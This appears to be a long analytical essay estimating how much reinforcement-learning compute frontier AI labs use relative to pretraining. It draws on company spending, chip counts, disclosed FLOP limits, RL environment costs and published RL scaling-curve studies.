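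The number of parameters cancels out of the ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute, so a larger network doesn't lower the ratio by itself. The ratio falls if the developer increases pretraining tokens by a larger factor than RL tokens. This is easy to do with a new base model, because the developer can start a large pretraining run as soon as the chips are available, while RL needs new tasks that are hard enough for the better model.

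The loss data can't establish how much OpenAI's pretraining compute grew in 2026. Scaling laws relate loss to compute through a power law and a floor, the part of the text that no model could predict. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is for its data. With an exponent of 0.15, close to the usual published value, and no improvement in algorithms, the compute needed to go from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would be:

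compute multiple = ((0.902 − floor) ÷ (0.761 − floor))^(1 ÷ 0.15)

This is about 3 times with a floor of zero, 9 times with a floor of 0.4, and 66 times with a floor of 0.6. Better algorithms would reduce all three multiples, possibly to 1. In that case, OpenAI's base models would have improved greatly without any increase in pretraining compute, and the ratio would have kept rising with RL.

Pachocki's proposed policy would probably push the ratio up. Kaplan warns that if developers agreed to limit pretraining loss, they would turn to smaller, cheaper base models with very heavy RL, and might even move next-token training into the RL stage. A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening the final model, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining. Under such a limit, two models with equal published losses might no longer have equally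 good base models, and outsiders would overestimate what RL had added.

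## Company accounts, compute totals and spending on RL environments

A company cannot use more compute for RL than it has. The top-down method starts from a company's total spending on compute, or from the number of chips it controls, and removes the parts that went to other things:

RL in final runs = total compute × share used for research × share of research used in final runs × RL's share of final runs

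Outsiders have reasonable estimates of the first quantity and a few estimates of the next two, but they rarely know RL's share of final runs. Setting that share to 1 gives an upper limit on RL, and any lower value is an assumption.

### Final runs as a share of research compute

In March 2026, Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million, or 9.6%, went to final runs. MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs, or 22.6% of its $141 million total. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, spent about $27 million, or 12.3% of its $216 million total.

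The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The research totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the two Chinese companies filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. They cover the year to September 2025 for MiniMax and the year to June 2025 for Z.ai. Denain and Wu matched each year of spending to the models released in the year starting one quarter later, since a company pays for training before it releases the model. By that rule, OpenAI's 2024 spending covers o1 and GPT-4.5 but not the full o3, which came out in April 2025.

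To estimate the cost of the final runs, they converted each model's FLOP count from Epoch AI's database into GPU-hours and then dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values for utilisation, the price of a GPU-hour and any missing FLOP counts. Each repetition used the same utilisation and price for all models, so an error in either shifts the whole total instead of averaging out across models.

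Much of the uncertainty for MiniMax comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost $18 million, with a 90% interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, close to the other two companies. That figure is somewhat too low because the denominator still includes research spending on Hailuo.

Denain and Wu count both pretraining and post-training in a final run, so their shares give only an upper limit on RL. This limit can be far above the cost of one model's RL. MiniMax spent $32 million on final runs, and MiniMax-M1's RL stage cost $0.53 million, or 1.7% of that amount and 0.4% of what the company spent on research compute. MiniMax released other models trained with RL that year, so its total RL spending was higher.

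The RL part of the final runs is also the hardest to price, because Denain and Wu give two ranges for RL utilisation. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 10% and 3%, so each RL FLOP costs about three times as much under the lower range.

### RL outside the final run

The rest of the research compute goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and models the company never releases. A good deal of that can be RL. A team comparing two reward rules may train several small models with each. Before adding tasks to a large run, the developer may have a model attempt each one several times and remove those it always or never solves. An older reasoning model may write examples for the new one to imitate. All of this produces rollouts that don't directly update the released model.

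Suppose that, of the $500 million OpenAI spent on final runs, $50 million went to RL and $450 million to pretraining. If development took the same shares as for Olmo 3 (68.5% of pretraining and about 92% of RL), OpenAI would have spent $1.4 billion on pretraining and $625 million on RL, including development. The ratio of RL to pretraining would be 11% in the final runs and 44% with development included. OpenAI's real split is unknown, but both ratios are consistent with the $5 billion total.

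These figures are also shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that chips are less busy during research than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The final runs' share of FLOP is therefore probably higher than their share of dollars.

MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits the explanation that a company following others can skip some experiments. According to Anthropic, MiniMax also extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's lower share doesn't fit this explanation, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

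### What prospectuses disclose

The figure from MiniMax's prospectus covers all of its research compute, since the company rents all of it from cloud providers. Z.ai's covers only fees to outside providers, so it leaves out research on Z.ai's own hardware, though the company seems to own little. Both figures are totals for research compute, with no separate amount for RL.

Denain and Wu hoped that listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide more data. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's listing may not come until 2027, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

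Business Standard reported from Anthropic's amended filing that by April 2026 the monthly value of the company's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, exceeded its spending on staff, excluding stock. It also reported that this value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Anthropic's staff use Claude to write code, run experiments, automate evaluations, and generate and process training data. These figures don't separate RL from pretraining, but they suggest a large new use of research compute that is neither, since Claude is not being trained when it designs an experiment. If that use keeps growing, final runs will make up a smaller share of research compute even if they get bigger.

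Outside breakdowns of company spending are no more detailed. Epoch AI divides the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else. For Anthropic, it relies on reporting by The Information and can't separate staff costs. In December 2025, Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of about $9.7 billion for the year, covering everything from salaries to serving customers.

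### From chip counts to a limit

Chip counts give a limit in FLOP without any assumption about prices. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic probably had over 1 million. Epoch AI's introduction to its data on who uses AI chips gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind, which is wide because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

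The table starts from OpenAI's chips running for a year. The 10% share for final runs is Epoch AI's figure for 2024, and the two halves are assumptions. All the FLOP figures assume 10% utilisation, which is plausible for RL.

| Compute included | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI's chips for a year | 14.9 billion | 5.4e27 |
| Half of that, for research | 7.4 billion | 2.7e27 |
| A tenth of the research compute, for final runs | 0.74 billion | 2.7e26 |
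| Half of the final runs' GPU-hours, for RL | 0.37 billion | 1.3e26 |

The last figure is a fortieth of the first and still covers every model OpenAI might train that year. The chip count does rule out some extreme claims. For example, OpenAI could not have done a single RL run of 1e28 FLOP in 2026 without many more chips or much higher utilisation.

Spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI also says that OpenAI committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026. These budgets could pay for far more RL than anyone has estimated for a single model, so they no longer narrow the range of estimates much.

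### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A limit on one model's training compute is much more informative. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5 had used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. It reasoned that OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller base model because this brought larger gains per unit of compute.

If that is right, RL for GPT-5 used less compute than the difference between GPT-4.5's total and GPT-5's pretraining. Let f be GPT-5's pretraining compute as a fraction of GPT-4.5's total:

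RL-to-pretraining ratio of GPT-5 < (1 − f) ÷ f

The ratio is below 1 if f is a half, but could be anything up to 9 if f is a tenth. So GPT-5 could have had a high ratio with modest total compute, provided its base took much less compute than GPT-4.5. If, as Kourabi and Patel claim, GPT-5 still used GPT-4o's base, f would be small and the limit on the ratio weak.

### The 1e26 FLOP limit for Claude

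On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. According to IT之家, he said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. Kaplan gave the same limit in the article that disclosed Anthropic's losses.

The figure almost certainly includes RL. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish clarified on X that it covers post-training and RL. The legal context also supports this, because McCandlish was discussing the 1e26 threshold in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which counts fine-tuning and RL as well as the original training run. Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold to 1e25, because capable models can fall below the current one.

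It is less clear whether Anthropic counts the generation of rollouts or only the training on them. If it leaves generation out, its true RL compute is at least a third higher than what it counted.

The statement lowered at least one outside estimate. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commentator Vladimir Nesov recalled having guessed 3e26 FLOP for the original pretraining of the Opus 4 models. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. Nesov's new guess is 450 billion and 60:

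6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion = 3.0e26 FLOP

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion = 7.3e25 FLOP

Earlier estimates for the smaller Sonnet models were not too high in the same way. From Amodei's remark about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commentators had estimated its training compute at between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP, with a best guess of 4e25. In early 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

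The limit covers pretraining and RL together, so the most compute RL can have used depends on the ratio of RL to pretraining. If that ratio is r, RL takes r ÷ (1 + r) of the total. In an article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, which gives a ratio of 1% to 11%. The table uses 11% as its low ratio, along with two higher ones.

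| Assumed RL-to-pretraining ratio | Pretraining, at most | RL, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9.0e25 FLOP | 1.0e25 FLOP |
| 100% | 5.0e25 FLOP | 5.0e25 FLOP |
| 300% | 2.5e25 FLOP | 7.5e25 FLOP |

Nesov's revised guess that pretraining for an Opus 4 model took 7.3e25 FLOP would narrow this further. If the total was below 1e26 FLOP, RL used less than 2.7e25, or less than 37% of the pretraining compute. But Nesov chose 7.3e25 partly to fit under the 1e26 limit, so the 37% figure is no more reliable than that guess.

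Cursor's share of the compute for Composer 2.5 was an estimated 3.4e25 FLOP. A Claude model below the limit could have used that much compute for RL only if its ratio was above about 50%. If xAI used 3e26 FLOP of RL on Grok 4, that was more than three times the total training compute of most Claude models of 2026, which were much more capable than Grok 4. This makes the GPU-hour reading of xAI's chart a little more likely, although xAI may have used its compute less efficiently.

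A run under the limit can cost little compared with Anthropic's budget. For example, if a model used 5e25 FLOP for pretraining at 40% utilisation and 5e25 FLOP for RL at 10%, pretraining would cost about $70 million and RL about $280 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The total is 3.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

The limit has important exceptions, since McCandlish applied it only to "most" released models. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 1e26. Some of the cheaper models may also have learned from the larger ones, and their totals would then leave out the RL used to train those larger models. The limit is also unlikely to last. UA.News reported that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship from November to January, and Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5e27 FLOP.

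### What RL environments cost

Companies also spend money on the tasks themselves. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments at the start of 2026. Some hire developers to copy the interface of a well-known website, such as a food-delivery site, so that a model can practise ordering without using the real one. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost $6 million, which is little for OpenAI, and the company can reuse them for later models.

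The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, and that OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. They estimate that Surge, a large supplier of human experts and training data, has annual revenue close to $1 billion, though this includes work other than RL environments.

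To get from an environment budget to RL compute, one needs to know how much compute a developer uses on each task. Mechanize, a start-up that sells software-engineering environments, has argued that this amount is high and that cheap tasks therefore waste compute. In its example, a rollout takes 500,000 tokens, which cost $7.50 at $15 per million. The developer makes 64 attempts at a task each time and uses the task five times:

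500,000 × $15 ÷ 1 million × 64 × 5 = $2,400

If a developer spends $2,400 of compute on a task, it makes sense to pay a similar amount for a good task. Mechanize has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound if the inputs are right.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with the direction of the argument but not with the numbers. Greenblatt estimated that a hard software task takes 100 to 1,000 long rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each, or $10 to $1,000 in all. The number of rollouts is consistent with Mechanize's 320, so the disagreement is about the cost of each. Greenblatt put the cost lower because many RL tasks are smaller and need fewer tokens, and because the prices AI companies charge customers can easily be three times what the compute costs them.

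The invented model with 100 billion active parameters gives a rough check. For a rollout of 500,000 tokens, generation takes 1e17 FLOP and training takes 3e17. At 10% and 40% utilisation respectively, each rollout uses about half a GPU-hour and costs about $1, so 320 rollouts cost about $310. This agrees with the upper end of Greenblatt's range per rollout. However, the estimate leaves out attention, which could multiply the cost several times if the model processes all 500,000 tokens in a single context, so Mechanize's figure may be roughly right for the longest tasks.

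DeepSeek's average cost per task was far lower. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek-V3.2 trained on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. If its post-training used 266,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of V3's pretraining, and all of it went to those tasks, the cost was about $22 per task at $2 per GPU-hour. Including the other tasks V3.2 trained on would lower this average, but its post-training budget may have been well above a tenth of V3's pretraining, which would raise it.

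Greenblatt also expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute, because they can buy more chips through an established industry but can't quickly find ten times as many good tasks. If Anthropic spent the reported $1 billion on environments, that ratio would imply $10 billion of RL compute, which is more than all of its projected costs for 2025. If it spent equal amounts on both, as in Mechanize's argument, the $1 billion of RL compute would buy 500 million GPU-hours, or 1.8e26 FLOP at 10% utilisation. Even that is too much compute for the final run of a model below 1e26 FLOP, so most of it would have to go to experiments, unreleased models or several releases. Anthropic may also have spent much less than its leaders had discussed.

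### Why environment spending measures effort

The price of an environment mostly reflects the work of the people who build it, while the compute used depends on how often the model uses it and how long each attempt takes. A developer who buys a $20,000 website can run a hundred or a million rollouts on it without paying the supplier more.

Automation further weakens the connection between spending on environments and RL compute. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline called SWE-rebench, which starts from 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model works out how to install each program, and the pipeline then checks that the program's tests fail before the change and pass after it. This leaves 21,336 usable tasks with almost no human labour. A company that built all its tasks this way would spend very little on environments but could still use an enormous amount of RL compute.

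Scale AI is one of the largest data suppliers. Chetan Rane, its head of product for agents and RL environments, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved RL. Six months earlier, the share had probably been less than a quarter.

The headline goes further than Rane did. Rane was describing Scale AI's own projects, and suppliers like Scale AI have little to do with pretraining, which uses text that developers mostly collect themselves. If Scale AI moved staff from writing example answers to building environments, RL's share of its projects would rise even if no customer changed its ratio of RL to pretraining compute. Kourabi and Patel note that several AI companies stopped using Scale AI after Meta absorbed most of it in 2025, so part of the shift could reflect the change in customers.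 Rane did say that RL needs much more compute than earlier kinds of training, because of the calculations in each attempt, but gave no figure.

Still, the growth in demand for environments is evidence that developers were expanding RL in late 2025 and early 2026, because a company is unlikely to pay for thousands of environments and leave them unused.

### METR's review at Anthropic

During an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR saw the kind of data that outsiders are trying to reconstruct. Anthropic shared internal measures of progress in pretraining and RL, training compute in many areas, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also let METR interview about 15 staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

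Little of this reached the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speedup could give others a roadmap.

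METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused this. That fits McCandlish's statement a month later that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms.

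The finding doesn't show how Anthropic divides its training compute, because RL can grow rapidly without total compute growing any faster than before. For example, total compute could keep growing fourfold a year, from 10 units to 40, while RL grows twentyfold, from 1 unit to 20. Pretraining would then grow only from 9 units to 20, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute would rise from 11% to 100%.

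The Indian Express also describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. McCandlish's limit of 1e26 FLOP doesn't cover them, and in Denain and Wu's accounting they would count as research, not final runs. A large RL run on one of these models could therefore be missing from both estimates.

Anthropic has since begun to publish some of this information itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it names compute allocation as one of three measures it wants the public to be able to follow, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them. The compute measure could replace the estimates here only if it listed RL separately from pretraining, and final runs separately from experiments.

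## What scaling curves reveal about the amount of RL

Loss data suggest how much a model improved after pretraining, and the developer's budget limits how much compute it can have used for that improvement. A curve of test scores against RL compute might connect the improvement to the compute. If every tenfold increase in RL compute added 15 points to a score, a gain of 30 points would imply a hundredfold increase. To turn that multiple into an amount, an outsider would still need to know the RL compute at one point on the curve, and a curve measured on one model would have to hold for the model being estimated.

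### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the best-known attempt to interpret such curves, starts from two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. One plots accuracy on AIME against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes, but Ord judged that each covered a factor of about 100, and another version of the charts with relative numbers confirmed this.

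Ord then compared the slopes:

Inference: 20% to 80% over two tenfold steps = 30 points per step

RL: 33% to 66% over two tenfold steps = 16.5 points per step

The RL slope is about half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many tenfold steps for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes two steps of inference, or 100 times as much, and about four steps of RL, or 10,000 times as much. (The exact readings give 3.6 steps, or about 4,300 times.) As a general rule:

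RL multiple ≈ (inference multiple)²

OpenAI's launch chart for o3 has a similar slope. From the earliest version of o1 to the final o3, RL compute grew 10,000-fold and the score rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. Ord also found that o3, trained with ten times as much RL as o1, matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. The rule predicts a reduction by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

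The same method gives a rough estimate for GPT-5. On SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. Ord notes that this would be consistent with another tenfold increase in RL. But the rule squares the token ratio, which magnifies any error in reading the charts. If GPT-5 needed half as many tokens, the implied increase is fourfold, and if it needed a quarter, sixteenfold. A better base model or better training tasks could also have reduced token use without more RL.

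### Where the 1.01 comes from

Ord estimates that RL added something like 1% to the pretraining compute of the first reasoning models. In his example, the tenfold increase in RL for o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. If RL already equals pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much.

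The curves give only relative amounts of RL, so the 1% figure is an assumption about the starting point. Ord relies on the widespread belief that even o3 used far less RL than pretraining. The figure is plausible, since it lies between R1-Zero's ratios in FLOP and in GPU-hours.

Ord's most dramatic estimate, that RL must grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, depends on a longer chain of assumptions. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Two earlier studies suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much inference, and Ord squares that to get the increase in RL. In November 2025, he thought that RL had already grown about a millionfold while total training cost had at most doubled. The next millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a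 million, so he expected only another jump or two from cheap RL.

The estimate is very sensitive to the exponent. Ord's reasoning implies that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases as pretraining, so matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a million times as much RL. In the discussion of his article, one commenter guessed that the true factor was 1.5 to 2, which would lower the increase in RL to between 1,000 and 10,000 times.

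### Objections to the slope

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts that more inference is often a cheaper way to improve results than more RL, at least on tasks the model can already solve. It mainly objects that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts without full labels, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

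Epoch AI also thinks RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the training cost, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks. In published experiments, models trained with one recent recipe improved more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as models trained with GRPO, although the experiments were much smaller than o3's training. If OpenAI doubled its slope, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much RL instead of 10,000 times as much. An outsider who used the old slope would overestimate the increase by a factor of 100.

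Anthropic later said that most of its 2026 models stayed below 1e26 FLOP. This fits the objection, because the models' gains can't have required anything near a millionfold increase over 2025 levels of RL compute. But better pretraining explains some of those gains, so they don't measure the new slope of the RL scaling curve.

Epoch AI also disagrees with Ord about the cost of using the models. Ord argues that RL mostly helps by letting a model make good use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. It cites FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, on which o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only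 about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

Some of that saving comes from distillation, and Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models can be brittle and do better on benchmarks than in general use.

One commenter on Ord's article argued that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. If the older model can't solve a task with any amount of inference, no inference multiple is equivalent to the added RL, and the squared rule doesn't apply. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful and said he thought most of its benefit came from this. He had compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the version before it and found only a modest improvement at equal length, but the newer model could make use of about 30 times as many tokens.

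The other problem is that rollouts get longer during training. In the run that produced R1-Zero, their average length rose roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If a model's score rises steadily with the logarithm of its training steps, the slope will then be half as steep when the score is plotted against the logarithm of compute. Ord suggested this calculation in reply to a commenter, who agreed with it. Part of the shallow slope may therefore come from OpenAI's choice to let the reasoning grow, and a developer that controls the length could get a steeper one.

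Response length doesn't always grow steadily. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a run with a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again as it improved further. Meta published smooth RL curves in which the score rises by about the same amount with each doubling of training steps. But it didn't give the number of rollouts per step or their average length, so outsiders can't convert the steps into tokens or FLOP.

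### One bit from a million tokens

Ord makes a separate argument about information in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. A token from GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits. Because a trained model can already predict most of the text, Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of the run.

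In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most one bit for a whole rollout. If it passes with probability p, the average information is:

bits per rollout = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. The model therefore learns very little from a task it nearly always solves.

Ord thinks a million output tokens is a reasonable guess for a task at the frontier of what o3 could do. For the invented model with 100 billion active parameters, the comparison is:

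Pretraining on 1 million tokens: 6 × 100 billion × 1 million = 6e17 FLOP, for about 3 million bits

One rollout of 1 million tokens: 8 × 100 billion × 1 million = 8e17 FLOP, for at most 1 bit

Pretraining therefore offers about 4 million times as much information per FLOP as RL. Including the compute used for attention would widen the gap. With the 10,000-token rollouts that Ord assumes for o1's generation, the same calculation gives a ratio of 40,000.

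Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that a developer can raise the limit for RL by rewarding partial success. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful, while knowing the exact wording of a careless web forum comment is not. He guesses that RL produces deep skill in the areas it covers but much less of the breadth that pretraining gave earlier models.

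R1-Zero shows that the number of bits in a training signal poorly predicts how much ability a model gains from it. Its RL run had about 5.3 million rollouts, so the pass-or-fail rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. V3's pretraining supplied about 8 million times as much, assuming 3 bits per token, yet the RL run still raised the AIME score about fivefold.

The information gap doesn't explain the shallow slope either. A commenter pointed out that if RL were always 10,000 times less efficient, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but keep the same slope. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on, which can happen when rollouts get longer. Ord agreed that his explanation couldn't fully account for the pattern he had observed.

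An outsider also couldn't use the argument to estimate compute. R1-Zero's rewards would have carried the same number of bits whether its rollouts were 1,000 or 30,000 tokens long, but the longer rollouts would have taken at least 30 times as much computation.

### Experiments with known compute

Curves with proper axes come only from research runs. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, about four times as many as R1-Zero took on older chips. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems, and the model attempted each one 16 times after every 100 training steps.

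"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" first tests individual changes to the training method in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. It then combines the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removes them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, it uses runs of up to 100,000 GPU-hours to check whether the early part of a run predicts the rest.

The curve they fitted is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis:

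R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted results at two to three times the compute used for the fit. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the results up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000.

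Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same 50,000 hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, close to where the run levelled off.

However, the second half of the longest run was not hard to predict. With the published settings for large batches, the curve reaches 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. If the model started at a success rate of 20%, doubling the compute added only about two percentage points. An outsider would have to detect that difference to tell a 50,000-hour run from a 100,000-hour one.

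### Newer studies and the choice of curve

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which rises by the same amount for every doubling of compute and has no ceiling. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, and then continued training to step 350, almost twice the compute. The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps.

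After that, whether a straight line or an S-curve worked better depended on the training data. A model trained on 48,000 mathematics problems stayed closer to the straight line. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems, the model's performance levelled off and the S-curve worked better. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and average scores but less reliable for coding and planning. A mostly straight line, like the one in OpenAI's chart for o3, therefore doesn't show how close a model is to its ceiling.

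RL can be predictable over a much wider range in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents to play two computer games and predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. The predictions worked much better for Elo, a rating of relative strength, than for the average game score. The researchers could hold the method and the game fixed, which an outsider comparing two commercial models can't do.

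### From a score back to compute

To infer compute from a score, one has to turn the S-curve around:

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) ÷ (A − R))^(1 ÷ B)

The table applies this to five runs by Khatri and colleagues, using their fitted values and assuming that every model started at 20%. (A start at 30% would lower the results by 12% to 17%.)

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to reach 58% | GPU-hours to reach 60% |
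|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 16 attempts per problem | 61% | 9,500 | 17,400 |
| 8 attempts per problem | 58.5% | 15,000 | Never |
| Longer rollouts | 64.5% | 28,700 | 35,800 |
| Larger batches | 64.5% | 30,800 | 39,400 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71% | 8,100 | 9,300 |

A model that scores 58% could have had 8,000 GPU-hours of training or 31,000, even though all five runs used versions of the same recipe. Longer rollouts and larger batches make the model improve more slowly at first but raise the score it can eventually reach, so a developer that plans a long run will accept a lower score early on.

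The calculation is unreliable close to the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues repeated the standard run and estimated the error in its ceiling at about two percentage points. A score of 60% takes about 9,800 GPU-hours if the ceiling is 63%, but is unreachable if the ceiling is 59%. They also considered the curves for 8 and 16 attempts per problem essentially the same, so even the "never" in the table may be noise.

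Other changes to the recipe move the ceiling much further. In experiments that preceded ScaleRL, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A developer without this fix could have used ten times as much RL and still scored lower. The same study's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so more compute would not have helped.

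The result also depends on the base model. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The failure rate fell as a power of compute, and larger models generally learned faster, though the advantage shrank above 32 billion parameters. Curves fitted to the smaller models predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. But when they applied the same method to Meta's Llama 3 models, the 70-billion-parameter version peaked at about 50% on the test problems, compared with about 59% for the largest Qwen model. Someone who applied the Qwen curve to Llama's score would conclude that Llama had received much less RL.

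Shen and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining more directly. They trained small language models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on records of human chess games, and then used RL on chess puzzles. With equal RL compute, models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles, and models pretrained on more games improved faster with further RL. They found the same pattern with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Most of the chess runs were too short to show where performance would level off, so Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines in their main analysis.

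Differences like these are also common outside controlled experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that reasoning scores vary substantially even among models trained with a similar number of FLOP.

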